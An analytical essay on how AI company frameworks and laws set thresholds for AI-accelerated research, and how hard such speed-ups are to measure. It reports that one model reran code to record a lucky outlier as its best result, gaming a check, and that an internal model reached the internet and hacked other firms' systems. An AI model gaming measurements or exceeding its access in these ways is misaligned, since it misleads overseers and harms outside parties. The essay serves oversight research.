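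The example also shows how much faster the research itself would have to go. Automating research does not immediately produce more chips, so if training computation still grows 3-fold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for an 81-fold total. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one (3 × 3 × 3). On these numbers, Anthropic's doubling of all progress is the same as Davidson's tripling of software progress. His warning sign, a doubling of software progress, would raise effective compute only 27-fold (3 × 9), which is one and a half times the normal rate. A company could therefore have to pause under Davidson's proposal well before it reached Anthropic's threshold.

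Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve even less, because chip supply and diminishing returns limit the gains from extra work. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research effort. Doubling productivity would then make algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast. Effective compute would grow about 14-fold instead of 9-fold, making overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. To reach 81-fold growth, researchers would have to become nine times as productive.

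If algorithmic progress rises only with the cube root of effort, researchers would have to become 27 times as productive. Taken at face value, the twelvefold gain that some of Anthropic's staff estimated in October would cross the threshold under the square-root assumption but not under the cube-root one. Nobody knows the true relationship well enough to tell from a productivity estimate whether the threshold has been crossed.

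#### How the wording changed

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, and split it into two levels the following March. In version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The upper level was a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", and it came with a number. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and early 2024 effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year:

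4.2 (training computation) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (improvements after the main training run) ≈ 35

Two years of such growth compressed into one would be 35² = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, but it strongly affected the threshold, which would have been about 550-fold with a factor of 2 and about 2,200-fold with a factor of 4. The threshold applied to the world's most capable model, regardless of who built it, and did not separately test what caused the growth. As literally written, it could have been met by a large increase in chip purchases.

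Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the number. A model would now cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.1 then clarified that this does not mean researchers' productivity.

In version 3.4, released in July, Anthropic decided that constant or slowing AI progress would not count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might just continue if other factors kept slowing progress down. The company wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

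So if automation only sustains the present rate of progress, Anthropic will not cross the threshold until AI can replace its entire research staff. The policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that are heavily relied on and could carry out sabotage, which covers some of the danger of losing oversight.

Each rewording brought the threshold closer to what worries Anthropic, but made it harder for outsiders to check. Anyone could have compared the 1,000-fold figure with public estimates of effective compute, however rough. The current wording requires judgements about the normal rate, the cause of any change and the future trend. The wording may change again. UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

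#### What follows from crossing it

The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed more than the threshold itself. Under version 2.1, a model that crossed the upper level needed, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Anthropic also expected to have to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

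Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Besides the security projects, logging and reporting, Anthropic plans to test systematically how its models behave. It also plans to have an internal team that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined.

Crossing the threshold adds less new work than the full list, because Anthropic began or finished some of it early. It had launched the security projects by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed a version of the bug bounty goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October, five weeks before it told investors that it had met the threshold.

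The heavier measures are in the recommendations for the industry. Developers would have to argue convincingly that neither top-tier states nor malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, could steal their models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

Some of the duties attached to the threshold also apply to individual models, although no single model has a rate of progress. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. It calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses the automated research threshold. It is unclear whether a declaration based on future models, like Anthropic's in November, makes a review compulsory. METR's access to Anthropic's data in 2026 does not settle this, because Anthropic can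 invite a reviewer at any time.

The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve the risk reports and make the final development decisions based on them. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewer, who can embarrass the company but cannot overrule it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the text, though the reviewers could reveal whether their findings depended on it.

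Under version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic would normally have had to stop if it lacked the required safeguards, but it might have lowered the requirement if a careless competitor had crossed the same threshold. Version 3.4 requires a delay in only two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would be under the most pressure to keep going, Anthropic has promised only to strongly consider pausing.

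### OpenAI's one-fifth

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This level is defined by productivity, and when a model reaches it, OpenAI only has to strengthen security.

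A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept as an indicator either an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists, or a "generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", at a pace that OpenAI could sustain for several months. OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks. The same step would therefore have taken about 20 weeks in 2024, and three months at the faster pace would bring about 15 months of 2024 progress.

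This threshold is far higher than a doubling. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, five times that rate would mean growth of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, a year. OpenAI calls the speed-up a lagging indicator, and critics say it would come too late.

Calendar time has the advantage that outsiders can at least see when models come out. But OpenAI does not define what counts as a generation or as equivalent progress, or say how many months "several" means. If it replaced large releases with a small one every four weeks, someone would have to decide how many small releases make up a generation. That would require a common scale such as the ECI, and the framework does not name one.

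If OpenAI crosses the line, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, the heaviest consequence in any of the company frameworks. The framework imposes the same duty for cybersecurity, where OpenAI has already had to apply it. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that its Astra model might be Critical in that field, and it kept many Astra workloads paused until they met new security requirements. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later. OpenAI both wrote the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough, so a halt of this kind can be short.

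The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI can also relax its safeguards in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are easier to apply to a released model than to research speed, because a rival could speed up its research internally for months and OpenAI would have little way of confirming it.

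In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out new rules for monitoring, testing and isolating models during training, but no new threshold for self-improvement. The company was still using the April 2025 framework two weeks later, when its *Path to Astra* announced the cybersecurity rating. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its next stage. The one-fifth threshold appears to have stayed in place through these changes.

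### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate "critical capability levels" for accelerating AI research and for automating it. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can fully replace any team of Google researchers working on AI, at roughly comparable cost. The acceleration level refers to a rate, but Google DeepMind does not quantify it or specify the historical period.

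FutureSearch, a forecasting service, notes that the company listed both levels as not reached when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Without a number, outsiders have little basis to dispute that.

Google decides through its own internal governance bodies. The framework calls for stronger security at these levels, and for a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use and before a release. In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This exception is broader than OpenAI's because it has no list of conditions.

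The table puts the thresholds on one scale using Anthropic's example, in which effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, with training computation and software each contributing a factor of 3. The table ignores the differences between the baseline periods.

| Rule | Rate that counts | Growth in effective compute per year | Main duty | Exception for competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
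| Davidson, warning sign | Twice the software progress of 2020–23 | 27-fold | Pause unless protections are in place | For a speed limit, if a less cautious competitor would pull ahead |
| Davidson, danger threshold | Three times the software progress of 2020–23 | 81-fold | Have protections in place beforehand | As above |
| Anthropic | Twice the expected rate and the fastest extended rate without much help from AI | 81-fold | Security projects, logging, testing and reporting | Delay required only in two competitive situations |
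| OpenAI | Five times the pace of 2024, for several months | 59,000-fold | Halt development until safeguards are specified | Yes, with conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates | No figure | Stronger security and a safety review | Adoption may depend on other developers |

Lawmakers have no industry standard to copy. The companies' thresholds range from 81-fold to 59,000-fold, and disagreements about how to measure progress could add to the difference.

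### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the clearest case of a law built on company frameworks. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

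The law defines a catastrophe by the harm it causes, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Faster research matters under this definition only if it contributes to such an event.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish frameworks that apply to internal models. IFP points out that neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated research. Neither would have required OpenAI to reveal that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

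A company's own rate could still gain legal force in California, because the law requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. Anthropic, however, describes its scaling policy as voluntary and uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond it. Because vague commitments are harder to violate, the law gives companies a reason to leave exact numbers out of their binding frameworks.

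The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to referring to a rate of progress. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers developers of the most advanced models and lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of serious risk. Developers who sign up must define levels of risk and estimate when their models will pass the highest level reached so far, which means assuming a rate of progress. A regulator could compare these estimates with what happens and notice if companies kept reaching levels early, but no duty in the code depends on that comparison.

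None of these three instruments contains a numerical rate of AI progress.

IFP lists two 2026 bills in the US Congress that would add duties for internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to explain publicly how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model internally. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The government could compare the summaries over time, but they would not have to include any measure of research speed.

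The AI Incident Reporting Act refers directly to research speed. It would require companies to report an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This includes acceleration that could significantly shorten the time needed to develop or deploy more capable systems. A company might therefore have to report before the pace of its research had changed.

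The clause gives no number or baseline for "materially", so one company might report a 10% speed-up while another waits for a doubling. The phrase "when unprompted" could also exclude most of the research automation that companies now describe. In the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, for example, a person still starts the task with a high-level prompt. On a strict reading, a model could do nearly all of a company's research on instruction without becoming reportable under this clause.

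## How soon can a speed-up be detected?

Estimating a rate of progress takes at least two measurements of capability, made some time apart, and each measurement has an error. If the measurements are close together in time, even a small error can look like a large change of speed.

Suppose an index like the ECI has been rising by 15 points a year, and a regulator reads it once a quarter. Each reading misses the true value by about 3 points (one standard deviation), and the errors are independent of one another. Then the rate doubles to 30 points a year. The regulator knows the old rate exactly and estimates the new one by fitting a straight line to the readings since the change. The typical error in that estimate is its standard error:

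standard error = 3/√(Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²)

Here *t* is the time of each reading in years and *t̄* is the average of those times. After six months the regulator has three readings, at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 years, so the sum is 0.125 and the standard error is about 8.5 points a year. After a year it has five readings, so the sum is 0.625 and the standard error is 3.8.

| Time since the doubling | Readings | Standard error (points a year) | Extra 15 points a year, in standard errors | Ordinary progress gone by |
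| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 3 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 1 year |
| 9 months | 4 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 1.5 years |
| 12 months | 5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2 years |
| 18 months | 7 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 3 years |

Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they call something a change. The doubling would pass that test about 42% of the time at six months, 80% at nine months and 98% at a year. By the time detection is almost certain, at a year, capability has risen as much as it used to in two years.

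A long record from before the change would help, because it would also show where the index stood when the speed-up began. If the regulator knew that starting level exactly, the standard error at six months would be 5.4 points instead of 8.5. But the example already assumes the regulator knows the date of the change, an advantage no real regulator has.

The regulator could act sooner by accepting weaker evidence. For example, it could impose the duty whenever the last six months of readings give a slope of 30 or more. Six months after a real doubling of the pace of progress, this rule would detect it only half the time. If the pace hadn't changed, about 4% of the quarterly checks would give a false alarm, or one every six or seven years.

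It takes even longer to show that the rate has doubled than to show that it has risen. Distinguishing a true rate of 25 points a year from the threshold of 30 takes about 18 months of quarterly readings. If the true rate is exactly 30, half of all estimates will fall below it, however long the regulator waits.

Anthropic's estimate is 1.9 times the old rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In the worked example, the interval after a year would run from 1.5 to 2.5. Both intervals are entirely above 1, so the pace has clearly risen, but both include 2, so the data don't show whether it has crossed a threshold of 2.

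### Why real readings take longer

An error of 3 points is realistic but may be too small. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the model a score of 162.1 on the company's index, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Anthropic calculated the interval by refitting the index many times on random 80% subsets of the benchmarks. Because these subsets are so similar, the method would produce only half the usual sampling error for a plain average. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, the true figure may be closer to 5 points. With an error that large, the doubling would stand out by only about 2.5 standard errors after a year.

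The error is also largest for the newest models, whose scores matter most for detecting a speed-up. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that most of its benchmarks were too easy for the model, and therefore few could help estimate its score precisely. Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest source of uncertainty.

Errors can also persist from one reading to the next. A constant error would not affect the slope, but errors can build up, for instance if each new batch of benchmarks suits the latest models slightly better than the previous batch did. If each quarterly reading carried over all of the previous error and added a new random error of 3 points, even the best estimate of the slope would have a standard error of 6 points after one year and 4.2 after two. The doubling would then take two and a half years to become as clear as it was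 after one year when errors did not persist.

Companies don't release models on a schedule, either. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. The newsletter essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the score rose about 8 points between the two models, which would normally take half a year. But if each score has an error of 3 points, a rate measured over two months has a standard error of about 25 points a year, which is more than the normal rate itself.

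Anthropic's calculations for Mythos Preview show how much the measured speed-up depends on the choice of dates. Anthropic split its trend into an early and a late part and divided the late slope by the early one. With the split at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the split at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of about 4.3. The same scores therefore show either just under a doubling or more than a quadrupling.

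The estimate of the old rate also has a standard error, about 1.5 points if the regulator uses two years of quarterly readings. Because the threshold is twice the old rate, its standard error is twice as large. After a year at the new pace, the standard error of the gap between the estimated new rate and the threshold is therefore 4.9 points, compared with 3.8 if the old rate were known exactly.

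A feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, would be harder to catch in time than a sudden doubling. The rate would keep climbing, while a trend line through the past year's data shows roughly what the rate was six months ago. If the rate rose steadily from 15 points a year to 30 over twelve months and kept rising at that pace, the one-year trend would reach 30 only after 18 months, when the true rate was already 37.5.

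Writing up the results adds a final delay. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July. He thinks a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but is now quite long. If research is moving at double speed, a month's delay leaves out as much progress as two months would at the ordinary rate.

### OpenAI's fivefold speed-up

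OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement includes AI progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. One critic argues that the threshold would be reached too late, after roughly three years' worth of progress, and that nobody could measure the pace.

If "several" means six months, as the critic assumes, research at five times the normal pace would produce 2.5 years of progress in that time. Three years of progress would take just over seven months. The critic also assumes that the pace jumps fivefold overnight. If it instead rose steadily over a year, that year would bring three years of progress and the following six months at full speed another 2.5, for a total of 5.5. The three-year estimate is therefore slightly high under the critic's assumptions, but probably too low overall.

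The claim that nobody could measure the speed-up is weaker. On the index in the worked example, fivefold progress means 75 points a year, or 60 more than normal. The gap would reach 3.5 standard errors after three months and seven after six, so a fivefold speed-up would be far easier to detect than a doubling. The critic notes that Epoch AI's estimate of how fast algorithms improve has a range of about a factor of three, but a fivefold rise would still stand out.

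Detection is slower when the rate of progress is close to the threshold. Fourfold progress would be 60 points a year, 15 less than fivefold, so telling them apart takes as long as telling a doubled rate from a normal one. OpenAI could need a year of quarterly readings to show whether it had crossed the threshold, and by then it would have made four or five years of progress at the normal rate.

The critic would rather have OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months of human work, or about 350 working hours. This limit doesn't require waiting for a trend, because a single good measurement can show that a model has crossed it. But no such measurement exists yet, because METR's current tasks are reliable only up to about 16 hours.

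### Finding the cause

Even a clear speed-up could have a cause other than AI, so Anthropic's threshold also includes a condition on the cause. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic uses the overall pace of progress only to rule out a speed-up caused by AI, since there can't be one if progress has not accelerated.

That reasoning is sound if nothing else is slowing progress and enough time has passed for a speed-up to show. A flat trend in the first months is weak evidence against a speed-up, because even a doubling of the rate of progress would usually go undetected at six months.

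When Anthropic saw its trend bend upwards at Mythos Preview, it gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling to AI. The most direct came from interviews, in which the people behind the advances it could identify said they had made them without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic concedes that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the details would reveal its research, though outside reviewers saw more of the details. But researchers' accounts of how much AI helped them are unreliable, as METR's trial with software developers showed.

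A larger training run was the obvious rival explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a guess that Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ computing operations to train, which is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend. It could still have been a jump for Anthropic, in which case the company's progress might slow again once its training runs return to trend.

Another reason was that a gain in staff productivity does not speed up progress by the same factor. Anthropic calculated that the fourfold gain its staff reported with Mythos Preview would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold.

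Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety research group, disputes that calculation. It assumes that

research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

and that better algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs providing the rest. If staff work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times the old pace. A doubling of progress needs research to go 2.5 times as fast, which takes labour 5.3 times as fast. (The earlier square-root example needed a ninefold gain, mainly because it credited algorithms with only half of all progress.)

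The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the gain needed for a doubling falls from 21-fold to 3.7-fold across that range. Anthropic's 40-fold figure would need an exponent of about 0.25, just below that range. Anthropic has not published its model, so outsiders cannot see why the company is so much more pessimistic about what extra labour can do.

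Under the formula, a company could also double its research speed without any help from AI, by doubling both its labour and its computing power for experiments. Redwood Research considers extra people much less useful than making the existing ones faster, so in practice the company would have to more than double its staff. Crediting AI with a speed-up therefore requires knowing how hiring and the computing budget, which both depend on money, changed over the same period.

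Redwood Research doubts the fourfold gain itself. Its own low-confidence guess is that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, which by the same formula would speed up progress by only about a fifth. The fourfold figure came from an informal, optional Slack poll of staff. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that they picked from fixed options and that the question used a 1.25-fold gain as its example, which may have lowered some answers. Anthropic later wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected the true gain in March to be somewhat lower than the poll result.

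Anthropic also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. In each case the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Because Anthropic checked only the positive claims, it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed. Still, people's views of who contributed what changed over the following weeks, which is a reason to be cautious about early judgments.

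The remaining reason is that the index measures past progress. Mythos Preview cannot have sped up the work that produced it, because it did not exist yet. Redwood Research replies that this should make people more worried, because if weaker models had sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more. That seems right, but Anthropic's point also creates a problem for regulators. The evidence of what a model contributes to research arrives only with the models that people build using it, so a rule triggered by such evidence always takes effect at least one generation late.

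#### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic based its verdict on Mythos Preview mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than on any of these four. After talking to staff and watching them work, the officer judged that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was an even chance it could do so after three months of work on the surrounding tools.

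Anthropic supported the judgement with examples of failures. In one, Mythos Preview reran identical code to get a better measurement by chance, then recorded an outlier as its new best result. But the model surpassed the best human results on Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer be used to rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic concluded that it had not, but with less confidence than for any previous model.

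Anthropic used the same approach for Opus 5 in July. The index showed no sign of further acceleration, and Anthropic reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling caused by AI. Those measures, which combine productivity estimates with data on staff's AI use and output, suggested that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. Staff also adopted Opus 5 less eagerly than the company would have expected if the model were much better at research than those they already had. Outsiders can check very little of this evidence, because Anthropic publishes little of the data, for competitive reasons, and its index relies mostly on internal benchmarks.

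### METR's check on Anthropic

An outside reviewer could fill that gap, and METR tried to for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It had already admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Most of its tests were too easy by then, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

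METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest possible answer was a chance of less than 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, the survey would have recorded a unanimous "unlikely". The survey's title and introduction also stated that the company would use the answers to rule the threshold in or out, and one table included questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

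Five of the 16 participants initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR saw no sign that the follow-up had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

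METR's objection that matters most for a rule about speed is that the survey asked the wrong question, which was whether AI could replace researchers. AI that can't replace them might still carry out all the engineering and experiments while people set the direction, and METR thought this could speed up progress massively. A company that tests only for full replacement could miss that acceleration.

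Despite this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The second kind of evidence takes months to build up and does not exist for models that a company keeps to itself, where a speed-up would probably appear first.

The review was also slow: METR began on 6 March and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. METR wants future reviews to limit the company to redactions.

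METR recommended surveying more people, with neutral questions and more finely graded answer options, including one for a chance below 1%. It also suggested that Anthropic report algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs over time, as earlier indicators of AI progress. Data on inputs would also help identify the cause of a speed-up by showing what else changed.

### The dispute of September 2026

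In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of drastically faster progress. In July his company had found no sustained doubling caused by AI, and Epoch AI's index was still rising at its old pace. These claims concern different quantities, so they conflict less than they seem to.

Part of the confusion comes from the baseline. In June, Anthropic had written that the rate of improvement was accelerating, because the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every four months instead of every seven. That is 1.75 times as fast as the trend from years earlier, whatever the cause, and is compatible with finding that AI had not doubled the rate of progress. IFP still gave the doubling time as seven months in a report that used data from August, so even careful readers of the same measure could start from different rates.

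Epoch AI's index also tracks the best released model from any company, while Anthropic's index tracks the company's own models. A company catching up with its rivals could improve much faster than before without raising the overall best score.

A recent speed-up would not have shown up in Epoch AI's trend either. If the rate of progress had doubled in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best score would be only about 6 points above the old trend by September. A line fitted to two years of quarterly readings would be steeper by about 2 points a year, little more than the standard error of the slope. The steady slope is good evidence against an industry-wide doubling that began in 2025, but weak evidence against one that began in the spring, and weaker still against one inside a single company.

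The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to compare the two indexes directly by converting Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale, and got a smaller jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* urges caution about this result because he used a Claude model for the conversion and at least one older model's score doesn't match the public figure. The essay also notes that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores on its own index. Neither Naam's comparison nor such tuning explains the bend in Anthropic's own trend, unless the tuning had recently increased.

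People also disagreed over whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of a steeper trend. The two look the same until later models are scored. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, though it was never Anthropic's strongest model. Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April, and Opus 5 reached 162.1 in July. Over that time, the old rate would have added more than 4 points and a doubled rate nearly 9.

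Those scores were only weak evidence for a single jump. Each had an error of several points, and Anthropic recalculates the index whenever it adds models, so scores from different months are not exactly comparable. More importantly, the scores excluded the unreleased models that raised METR's figure above Anthropic's in the autumn.

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, as METR thought plausible, it took almost four months to tell its investors. At double speed, that would be nearly eight months of ordinary progress.

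## Why do measures change when they become targets?

Once a duty depends on the rate of progress, the company that supplies the readings has a reason to distort them. Such distortions do not average out over many readings, as accidental errors tend to. The link between the readings and the research can also change without anyone cheating. Several economists and social scientists noticed this in the 1970s, and people now conflate their different claims under Goodhart's name.

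### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks could not set inflation directly, so they had begun trying to control it by targeting the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to count money, and each country picked the count that had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the counts that central banks had chosen as targets. He concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

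Goodhart meant this as an offhand remark and based it on limited evidence. The oil shock, high inflation and a property crash had disturbed the same figures. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes how Britain had also changed its whole approach to monetary management in 1971, with troublesome results. Britain announced a target for M3, a broad measure of money, only in July 1976, according to *The 1981 Budget*, so the British figures available in 1975 could not show the effect of that announcement.

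His account also covers the people who set the target. They want to show that they have met it, so they may adjust their own behaviour or ignore others manipulating the result. A regulator that had promised to keep AI progress below some rate would face the same temptation.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. In one of his examples, officials judged police departments by the share of crimes solved, and some officers made the statistic unreliable by not recording complaints. Burglars could also get lighter sentences in plea bargains by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed, which damaged justice itself. Similarly, an AI company could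 corrupt a measure of its rate of progress by understating that rate, or distort its research by moving it into areas the tests don't cover.

Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained how a statistical relationship can stop holding without any corruption. People plan around what they expect the government to do. If the policy changes, their plans change, and so does any relationship that economists estimated from the old behaviour.

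His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. In his model, sellers see the price in their own market and have to guess how much of any rise is general inflation. They produce more only if they think their own product has become relatively more valuable. Output therefore differs from its trend by

θ × β × (actual prices − expected prices)

Here prices are in logarithms, β is how strongly sellers respond to a change in relative prices, and θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level. If a government saw output rise with inflation and tried to raise output permanently through permanent inflation, sellers would come to expect the inflation, and the term in brackets would return to zero. An erratic policy also weakens the effect of each surprise. If σ² rises from τ² to 3τ², θ falls from 1/2 to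 1/4, and the same surprise produces half as much extra output.

Similarly, a company that knows it will need a licence if progress doubles might hire differently, postpone a training run or spread out its releases. A relationship between benchmark scores and research speed that held before the licence requirement might then fail, even if companies reported every score honestly. Lucas does offer regulators some encouragement, because he thought economists had some hope of forecasting how people would respond to a rule that the government announced in advance and everyone understood. He considered the response to a series of improvised decisions unpredictable.

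The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's article on the auditing of British universities. This is the most sweeping version, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency and Campbell of a matter of degree. Strathern's own example is milder. As students come to expect an upper second-class degree, it becomes less useful for telling them apart. A rate of progress could lose its value in the same way. If every AI company kept its rate just below a doubling, all their reports might be accurate and still not help a regulator decide which company to inspect.

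### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. More than one can occur at once, but they have different remedies.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure is the true value plus a random error, then picking out the highest readings also picks out the luckiest errors. When both the true values and the errors follow a normal distribution, and the errors average zero, the expected true rate behind a reading is

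average rate + (reading − average rate) × *V*/(*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance of the true rates and *E* is the variance of the errors. Suppose companies' true rates average 1.2 times the baseline, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation. A company that measures exactly 2 then has an expected true rate of only 1.2 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 1.6. Many of the companies that such a threshold caught would not really have doubled their pace.

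*Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form seems the easiest to beat, because a regulator can use the formula to correct the reading. That requires knowing how much true rates vary between companies, which is hard to estimate from the few at the frontier. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that noise doesn't feel like what the original law was about. Noise may still have been part of it, because the central banks chose whichever count of money had fitted best in the past, and some of that fit was probably luck.

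In extremal Goodhart, a measure moves outside the range in which people learned what it meant. Under Redwood Research's formula, making staff 1.5 times as fast with the same computing power makes research about 1.25 times as fast. A regulator who had seen only small gains might conclude that research speeds up by half as much as staff do. If staff then became twelve times as fast, that rule would predict research at 6.5 times its old speed, while the formula gives 3.9. The rule worked for small gains only because the formula's curve is nearly straight in that range.

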